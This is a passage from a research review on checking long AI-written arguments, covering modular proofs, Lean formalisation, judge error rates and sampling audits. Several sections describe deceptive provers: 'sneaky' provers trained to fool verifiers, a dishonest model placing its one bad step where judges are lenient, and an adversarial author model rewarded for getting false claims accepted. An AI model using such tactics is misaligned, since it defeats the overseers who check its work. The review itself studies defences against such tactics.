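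The format also limits the length of a step but not its difficulty. A two-line module can contain a gap that would take an expert a month to fill. Barkallah and colleagues ask the model that checks the modules to distinguish such gaps from steps that an expert would find obvious, so the model must also judge how much one step may contain.

### Testing the format

Their system starts from an ordinary proof and has four stages, all of which use the same language model:

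1. The model rewrites the proof as modules. It then compares the modules with the original and tries again if the meaning has changed.
2. It checks each module in a separate call, on the assumption that the results the module cites are correct.
3. In a final call, known as the calibrator, it reads the original proof, the modules and all the objections, and decides which objections point to real errors.
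4. The program repeats the process several times and reports an error if any run found one.

A calibrator is useful because false alarms add up. A judge who wrongly objects to 5% of good modules will object to at least one module in 40% of flawless ten-module proofs.

Barkallah and colleagues compared the modular system with a plain judge, in which the same model reads the whole proof in one call. On 200 model-written solutions to competition problems, both found about 90% of the bad steps after eight runs, but the modular system wrongly flagged 28% fewer good steps. In one solution, an earlier result showed that a set can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, which is false for a set such as {1, −2}. The model found the error when it had to check the lemma against the exact wording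 of the earlier result.

Research papers were much harder. On mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. Both methods also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may be real. The last test used 16 model-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. One run of the modular system found 66% of these and the plain judge found 54%, a difference of only about three errors. About three quarters of each method's objections were correct.

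Barkallah and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Change | Effect on the competition solutions |
|---|---|
| Don't compare the modules with the original | Slightly worse |
| Judge all the modules in one call | Worse, but still better than the plain judge |
| Treat every objection to a module as a real error | Worse than the plain judge |
| Don't rewrite; judge each original step with the whole solution in view | Takes about 56 calls per solution to find as many bad steps as the plain judge finds in one |

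The third row counts against checking modules in isolation. Without the calibrator, which rereads the entire original proof and may report errors that no module check found, separate checks did worse than reading the proof. The second row suggests that some of the benefit comes from the rewriting itself, which makes a proof clearer even to a judge who reads all of it.

When a model rewrites a proof, it may introduce an error that the author never made, or it may repair one and so get a faulty proof accepted. The instructions forbid both and require the model to leave unsupported assertions unsupported. But after three failed attempts to rewrite a competition solution, the program uses the last rewrite, even if the comparison still shows that the meaning has changed.

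Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write their proofs as modules from the start, which would make translation unnecessary. But the prover would then choose the modules, so a dishonest one could put its one bad step in whichever module a judge is most likely to accept.

### One bad module in a hundred

Suppose a model rewrites a 1,000-step argument as 100 modules of ten steps each, and one step is bad. Checking 20 random modules gives a 20% chance of finding the bad step, the same as checking 200 random steps. A 95% chance requires checking 95 modules, or 950 steps. Smaller modules wouldn't help, because there would be more of them and still only one would contain the bad step.

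A PCP encoding makes an error conflict with much of the text, whereas dividing an argument into modules confines the evidence of an error to one module. A checker assumes that the results a module cites are true, so module 4 in the proof about 12 passes even though it depends on the false module 3. The same separation lets an author repair one module without changing the others.

Judges can check modules in parallel, so a hundred judges with one module each can finish as quickly as one judge with one module. They can work in any order because, if every module is correct given the ones it cites and the citations don't form a circle, then the modules that cite nothing are true, so the ones that cite only those are true, and so on up to the conclusion.

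The total reading goes up, though. If each ten-step module also carries five lines of premises, the judges read 1,500 lines instead of 1,000. The extra reading is worthwhile when the judges are copies of an inexpensive model, but not when the only judge is a person with 15 minutes.

Modules would work better with debate than with random sampling, because the judge can assess a disputed module without reading the rest of the argument. The prover also can't defend the module by claiming that a word means something else elsewhere in the argument, because the module has to contain or inherit the definitions it uses.

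### Translating steps into logic

If a model translates a step into formal logic, a program called a solver can check it exactly. Suppose managers have access to a building, Alex is not a manager, and a model concludes that Alex has no access. The solver checks whether the premises could be true while the conclusion is false. They could, because people who aren't managers may also have access, so the step is invalid. If the premises were instead that engineers have access and Alex is an engineer, it would follow that Alex has access, because that conclusion couldn't be false while the premises were true.

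Several systems put a model's reasoning into a form whose steps can be checked separately. FoVer and VeriCoT translate it into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about some or all objects, while Safe translates it into Lean. *PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sentences in natural language but makes the model produce one inference at a time and name its premises and rule, so that a program can check each inference against a chosen logic. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* uses a similar format but covers only arithmetic reasoning.

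*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents PROOF-R1, a system that uses a solver to train models. A model can use a conclusion as a premise in later steps only if the solver derives it from the premises the model named. The system also traces the final answer back through its premises, and gives credit for a right answer only to the steps that the answer depends on.

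Trained with PROOF-R1, the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B answered 92.6% of a set of hard logic puzzles correctly, and 90.2% of its steps passed all the logical checks. Training without the solver's checks on individual steps reduced accuracy only to 90.3%, but reduced the share of steps that passed to 57.7%. So a model can get nearly as many answers right with much worse reasoning. However, the puzzles supply every premise in formal notation as well as in prose, so these results measure deduction but not translation from prose into formal notation.

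Translating an argument into formulas can hide the fault that a solver is supposed to find. The solver accepts the step in the footbridge memo if the translator uses one symbol for both senses of "major", and rejects it if the translator uses two. The solver can't check which translation is right. Translating the formula back into prose and comparing it with the memo wouldn't help either, because a single symbol for "major" turns back into the word "major" both times.

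A solver can help a judge choose between two candidate translations. Suppose a rule says that the bridge closes if there is ice or high wind and no warden is present. If there is ice and a warden is present, the bridge closes under one reading of the rule but not the other. In *Divide and Translate*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2024) use a solver to find a case on which two translations disagree, then ask a model which translation fits the sentence. A concrete case may be easier to judge than a formula, but the method can't help if both translations are wrong in the same way.

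### From prose to a succinct certificate

The most complete route from prose to a sampled check turns the whole argument into a formal proof:

1. A model translates the claim and its argument into Lean.
2. A judge confirms that the Lean statement means the same as the original claim.
3. A program checks every step of the Lean proof.
4. The prover produces a short certificate that the program accepted the proof.

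The certificate can be a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes SNARKs as cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly, which a verifier can check without repeating the computation. Sampling works here because the program's run is a formal computation, so the prover can encode the record of that run, as in Kilian's protocol, so that any error affects much of the encoded text.

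This saves computer time but very little human judgement. Anyone can already run a checker on Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean, so a certificate would only save them the time that takes. The certificate also depends on the checker being correct, since a bug could make the checker accept a false theorem. Independent checkers reduce that risk. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one written in Lean itself, which can check the whole of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original checker.

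The second step has no such safeguard. Suppose a contract forbids a company from ever withdrawing more than it has deposited, and a model writes that the company has complied. The model translates this into Lean as the statement that deposits minus withdrawals is never below zero, using natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) for all the amounts. But when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0. The statement is therefore true of every company, even one that has withdrawn millions too much, and both the proof and any certificate for it are valid.

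Prose modules have the same weakness. For the research problems, Barkallah and colleagues also checked that the submitted proof addressed the problem as posed, rather than a version with an extra assumption, a missing case or a weaker conclusion.

Formalisation still greatly reduces the judge's work. Suppose the 1,000-step argument relies on 30 facts about the world. If Lean accepts the proof, the judge doesn't need to check whether the intermediate steps match the prose. Instead of judging 1,000 steps, the judge compares 31 statements (the 30 facts and the conclusion) and their definitions with the original, and checks the facts against records. The judge has to check all 31 rather than a sample, because one false premise may be enough to make the conclusion false.

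The intermediate steps matter to someone who wants to know whether the written argument is sound. If Hansen's team is right that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof don't correspond, Lean's acceptance of the proof doesn't show that the paper's argument is sound.

In May 2026 Barkallah and colleagues wrote that formalising research mathematics could take months or years of expert effort, even with help from AI. Alpöge's proof suggests that this is changing quickly. A legal opinion is harder to formalise, because someone would have to define terms such as "reasonable" in Lean, and lawyers could dispute the definitions.

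### Training models to write checkable arguments

A developer can also train a model to write arguments that a particular verifier can check. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier. For example, a model might output 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, along with the equation 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier confirms the subtraction and checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

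According to *How to Avoid Debate*, self-proving models keep the standard soundness guarantee, which means that no wrong answer can pass the check, whatever the model writes. Completeness holds only over a distribution of questions, so the model may fail to prove some correct answers. The method works for problems that already have an interactive proof. People have to design the verifier by hand, as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes, and nobody knows how to do that for a literature review.

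A learned verifier can read ordinary prose but lacks that guarantee. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small verifiers to predict whether a solution is correct. They also trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and "sneaky" provers to write incorrect ones that fool it. Over repeated rounds, the helpful provers became more accurate and the verifiers became harder to fool.

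Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to judge the solutions in limited time. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The improvement is useful if the developer knows that the model is trying to help, but the decline reduces soundness for human judges, because soundness depends on how well they judge the sneaky prover's solutions.

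A successor, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), separates finding an answer from arguing for it. A fixed model, the solver, chooses the answer, and a second model learns to write a checkable argument for it. Keeping the solver fixed prevents the "legibility tax", which is the accuracy a model can lose when it is also trained to make its arguments easy to check.

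The paper calls a prover checkable if some verifier always accepts its arguments for correct answers and no adversarial argument can make that verifier accept a wrong answer. The second condition covers every possible argument, but a training run can test the verifier only against the arguments its provers produce.

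## How well are single steps judged, and what has been tested?

The best models find nearly every error in short formal proofs, but they do much worse on long proofs and on proofs in prose. They also reject many correct arguments. This is a serious problem for sampling because every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. Researchers have tested several ways to check an argument in pieces or several times, but in almost all of these tests the judge reads the whole argument.

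### Short proofs and long ones

Formal proofs give the cleanest measurements, because a program can determine the right answer. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave 24 models 300 proofs in a simple logical language. Half of the proofs were faulty, and the median length was 29 lines. A model had to say whether each proof was correct and, if it wasn't, identify the first error and its type. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% on this full task and 97% on the yes-or-no verdicts alone. The weakest models included GPT-4o, which scored 23% on the full task and 51% on the verdicts, close to chance.

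*FaithSieve* (2026) calls these two measures exact accuracy and binary accuracy. An opposing model that has to name the faulty step needs high exact accuracy. A judge given a single step only has to reach a yes-or-no verdict on that step, not on the whole proof.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also gave four of the strongest models 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, nine of which contained a single planted error. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, judging 69% correctly, but answering "correct" every time would have scored 82%. Even if Claude Opus 4.5 missed all nine errors, it must have rejected at least six of the 41 correct proofs, and GPT-5.4, which scored 48%, at least 17.

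This seems to favor giving judges small pieces. The long proofs were also more complicated, with assumptions nested about five deep on average, so length may not be the only cause. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write a bad inference in a proof and then reject the same inference when given it alone.

They also found that a model's standards can change from one proof to the next. GPT-5 objected to one proof because it skipped a step when applying a rule about negation, then accepted another proof that skipped the same step. The theory of sampling usually assumes that a judge gives the same answer to the same question.

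### Proofs in prose

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge 888 model-written proofs of university-level mathematics. Experts with doctoral-level training had decided which proofs were valid and marked the errors in the others. The last column of the table counts a rejection only if the model's explanation matched the experts' analysis.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
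|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

These proofs are harder to judge than average, because Kong and colleagues kept only those on which an automatic judge gave inconsistent verdicts. Stronger models have come out since. But a dishonest prover would also choose hard cases, so these figures may be a better guide to soundness than an average over easy proofs.

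Almost all of GPT-5.5's wrong rejections happened because it was too strict, treating conventional omissions and harmless choices of notation as real errors. The experts had marked such slips separately from fatal errors, because the first mistake in a proof is often not the one that invalidates it. A verifier that samples steps needs to make the same distinction, or it will reject sound arguments over minor slips.

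Nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted had faulty reasoning or a structural fault, such as an incomplete argument. Kong and colleagues think models struggle most with faults visible only in the argument as a whole. If so, local checks will miss some of these faults however good the judge is.

Competition problems are easier. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on human-graded proofs. The average of each model's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect proofs ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. When a model accepted a bad proof, it had often repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, or filled in a missing argument without flagging the gap.

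Asking the models for a strict step-by-step evaluation made them worse at judging proofs. It lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27.3%, mainly because the model rejected more correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step judge may overlook a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent problem. A judge shown only one step can't see that later part.

Checking has been tested less on arguments outside mathematics. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) used 112 short texts that people had turned into maps of claims and the links between them. They planted structural defects, such as claims that support each other in a circle, and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to review the maps. It found at least 93% of each kind of defect in all three of its runs. But it objected to 11 of the 112 correct maps, and gave inconsistent verdicts on about 6% of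 them when asked the same question three times. A simple program found every defect with no false alarms and was about 2,700 times faster. But the program can't tell whether one claim really supports another, and most prose arguments depend on that judgement.

### Expert readers

Most of these tests treat the experts' labels as correct, so they can't measure how often experts are wrong. If a model finds a subtle error that an expert overlooked, the test counts the model's finding as a mistake.

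Indirect evidence suggests that experts miss many errors. FrontierMath is a set of 350 difficult problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. According to a note in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a human review that year found errors in 42% of them, which led to 135 revisions and 12 removals. An AI-assisted review had already flagged fatal errors in about a third. Because these errors were in test problems, they don't show how often experts miss faulty steps in a proof.

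A fair test of experts would need proofs whose errors are known without relying on a reader's judgment. Researchers could write out in prose proofs that Lean has accepted, then plant an error in some of them. Without such a test, nobody can say whether replacing a model with a mathematician reduces the error rate per step from 20% to 10% or to 1%.

### What the judge's errors do to a sample

Suppose 5% of an argument's steps are bad. With a perfect judge, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad step. If the judge instead detects 80% of bad steps and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, each check has a 4% chance (0.05 × 0.8) of flagging a bad step, and 59 checks have about a 91% chance (1 − 0.96^59) of flagging at least one.

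Missed flaws do little harm here. False alarms do much more, because a faultless argument gets at least one flag with probability 1 − 0.95^59, about 95%. A verifier who rejects at the first flag would therefore reject almost every argument.

The verifier can have a second judge recheck each flagged step, and reject the argument only if both judges object. If the second judge has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are independent, both will object to a bad step 64% of the time and to a good one 0.25% of the time. The verifier would then reject only 14% of faultless arguments.

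The verifier could also keep one judge and reject an argument that gets four or more flags, since the 59 checks produce on average about three flags for a faultless argument and five for the flawed one.

| Rule, with 59 random checks | Rejects an argument with 5% bad steps | Rejects a faultless argument |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 99.5% | 95% |
| One flag that a second judge confirms | 87% | 14% |
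| One flag that two more judges confirm | 79% | 0.7% |
| Four flags | 77% | 34% |
| Five flags | 60% | 17% |

(The 99.5% in the first row is higher than 91% because it includes arguments that the verifier rejects only over a false alarm.)

Rechecking flagged steps takes far fewer checks than counting flags. With two confirming judges, increasing the sample to 115 steps brings the rejection rate for the flawed argument back to 95%, while the verifier rejects only 1.4% of faultless arguments. The extra judges recheck few steps, since the first judge flags only about six good steps in 115. To get both error rates down to 5% by counting flags, the verifier would need about 500 checks, which is half the steps in a 1,000-step argument.

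The figures for rechecking assume that the two judges make independent errors. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, the verifier still rejects a faultless argument 78% of the time. Kohli found that even different models share many errors, so a person would probably be more useful than another model as the second judge, and would have to check only a few steps per argument.

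None of this helps much when only one step is bad. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is bad, a judge with these error rates who reads every step once has an 80% chance of flagging the bad step, but will also flag about 50 good ones.

The calculation requires error rates for single steps, but most published figures are for whole proofs. For a rough conversion, suppose a judge rejects 21% of valid proofs, as GPT-5.5 did, and each proof has 20 steps. If false alarms are independent, the judge wrongly flags about 1.2% of good steps. At that rate, 59 checks would produce at least one false alarm for half of all faultless arguments.

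### Checking more than once, or in pieces

Kong and colleagues tested pessimistic verification, a rule proposed in 2025. The same model judges a proof eight times, and the proof passes only if all eight verdicts are favourable. They trained a judge on experts' annotations and tested the rule on 94 proofs kept out of that training. The rule raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

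These small changes show that the eight verdicts depended strongly on one another. If they had been independent, the rule would have rejected nearly every invalid proof, but also 81% of the valid ones. Instead, the later passes mostly repeated the first verdict. That is good for completeness, but further passes by the same model would probably find few of the remaining errors.

Naik and colleagues made repeated checks more useful by varying the prompts. One useful prompt told the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. On 140 faulty proofs, the strictest of 12 prompts found the error in 108, but at least one of the 12 found it in 137. Rejecting every proof that failed under any prompt would have caused too many false alarms, so their final system used 12 calls with eight different prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight calls accepted it. On one collection,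 this raised the score of the small model Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%.

Dividing the proof has had mixed results. Barkallah and colleagues needed a final reading of the whole proof to make their separate module checks worthwhile. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a system that marks each step of a proof, in turn, as verified, flawed or still open. On a set of 21 difficult proofs, an ordinary reading of the whole proof caught eight of the ten invalid ones. Some flawed proofs got past it because they presented false mathematical facts, unfamiliar to the model, in a rigorous-looking format. The step-by-step system was meant to address this, but it failed to verify three of the valid proofs. The test included too few proofs to show which method is better.

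Varying the amount of checking is closer to what a sampling verifier would do. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer 198 difficult science questions and support each answer with three to five subclaims. Claude Haiku 4.5 read all the subclaims, then accepted the answer, rejected it, or challenged the subclaim it found most suspicious. Haiku accepted Sonnet's unrevised answers to 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right. When Haiku had to make at least one challenge, it accepted unrevised answers to only 65% of the questions, but 89.9% of them were right. This requirement doubled the number of model calls from about three to six per question.

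Asking Sonnet each question eight times did about as well. All eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and those answers were right 91.5% of the time. But the two methods caught different mistakes, and answers that passed both were right 96.3% of the time.

More checking doesn't help when the verifier lacks the necessary knowledge, as Haiku did on Humanity's Last Exam. Sedoc and colleagues assume that the prover honestly defends its best answer, so their results don't measure soundness against a deceptive prover.

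| Method tested | What the judge read |
|---|---|
| Eight passes by one model | The whole proof, eight times |
| Twelve calls with different prompts | The whole proof, twelve times |
| Modules checked separately | Every module, then the whole proof |
| Strict step-by-step verification | Every step |
| Challenges to suspicious subclaims | Every subclaim, with follow-up questions on some |

None of these experiments checks a random sample of an argument's steps and leaves the rest unread. Guan and colleagues drew random samples when they tested their rewinding protocol, but only on images of handwritten digits. The experiments therefore provide error rates for the sampling calculation but don't test its prediction for prose.

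### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which form 372 families of related results. They are a natural case for sampling because there are far more of them than experts can quickly read. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems.

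OpenAI published Lean versions of many, but not all, of the proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told the news site Retraction Watch that about half of the results were published without full verification. OpenAI warned that some of the proofs without Lean versions could contain errors.

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same work. OpenAI also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. It says its internal audit found the problems.

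Outside readers have had more difficulty. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The mathematician also asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results and got the answer that the result was a serious hallucination. Models often reject valid proofs, so this answer is a reason to check the result but only weak evidence that it is wrong.

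The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the collection, but this isn't an estimate of the collection's error rate. They aren't a random sample, some of the corrections were minor, and errors that nobody has found yet aren't included.

Experts could get a proper estimate from a random audit. Suppose they draw 60 of the 722 manuscripts at random, read each one in full, and find no fatal error. If 36 or more of the 722 had one, this result would occur less than 5% of the time, so the experts could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the manuscripts are fatally flawed. If they would miss a fifth of the fatal errors, they would need to read 75 manuscripts instead of 60 for the same confidence.

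If they found three flawed manuscripts among the 60, their best estimate for the collection would be 5%, or 36 manuscripts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 100. They should also count by family, since one mistake can affect several related manuscripts, and report separately on those with and without Lean proofs.

The audit would reveal much less about any one theorem. The collection includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. If the experts didn't draw that manuscript, they would know only that it belongs to a collection in which most manuscripts are sound. A proof of a famous conjecture may be longer and more error-prone than the rest, so the collection's average may not apply to it. Someone who sampled steps within that manuscript would probably miss a lone sign error.

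The audit also couldn't show how reliable the model is in general. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. The error rate could be quite different among the unpublished answers.

### A decisive experiment

Researchers could test sampling on prose directly by comparing random, directed and complete checking on the same arguments, with the same resources, against a model trying to get false claims accepted.

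The researchers would need claims whose truth they already know. One set could be long mathematical deductions, in which every step is necessary. They would take Lean-checked proofs of about 1,000 steps, write them out in prose, and plant 0, 1, 10, 50 or 100 bad steps at random. Lean can confirm that the formal version of each planted step fails. Another set could be surveys, such as 1,000 letters that readers have carefully classified beforehand, with claims about what the majority supports.

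An author model would then write its own arguments for claims the researchers know are false. It would know the sampling rule, the budget and which model is the judge, and it could test drafts on a copy of that judge. It would have to submit its final text before the verifier drew the sample. The researchers would reward it whenever the verifier accepted a false claim. They wouldn't need to label bad steps to measure soundness, since every acceptance would be an error.

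Equal cost has to include the work of any opposing model. Suppose a small model can judge a step for one unit and a strong judge charges 20. A budget of 1,200 units per argument could then pay for any of these:

| Method | How it spends 1,200 units |
|---|---|
| Random | The strong judge checks 60 steps drawn at random |
| Directed | A small opposing model reads all 1,000 steps and names ten, which the strong judge checks |
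| Complete | A small model judges all 1,000 steps, then spends 200 units rechecking those it flagged |

The researchers should first adjust all three methods so that each rejects the same share of true claims with sound arguments, say 5%. Otherwise a method could appear sound just by rejecting almost everything. The strong judge could be a model in most trials and a human expert in the rest.

With a perfect judge, 60 random checks would find a planted flaw 6% of the time if one step is bad, 46% if ten are, 96% if 50 are, and more than 99% if 100 are. Real judges will do worse, and their error rates on planted flaws should account for the difference. Testing about 200 false claims for each method and density of flaws would be enough to distinguish a 10% acceptance rate from a 20% one.

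The comparison between planted flaws and the author model's own flaws matters most. In the deductions, the author model should learn to use a single bad step, which random checking should nearly always miss. Directed or complete checking might still catch it, depending on how well the small model recognises that step. In the surveys, the author model can't use fewer false entries than the claim requires, so random checking should keep working unless the author model finds entries that the judge misreads.

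If the verifier accepts many more false surveys from the author model than expected from the planted flaws, average accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to soundness, and a larger sample won't solve the problem. If it accepts about as many as expected, it could use measured error rates to decide how many entries of a survey to check.
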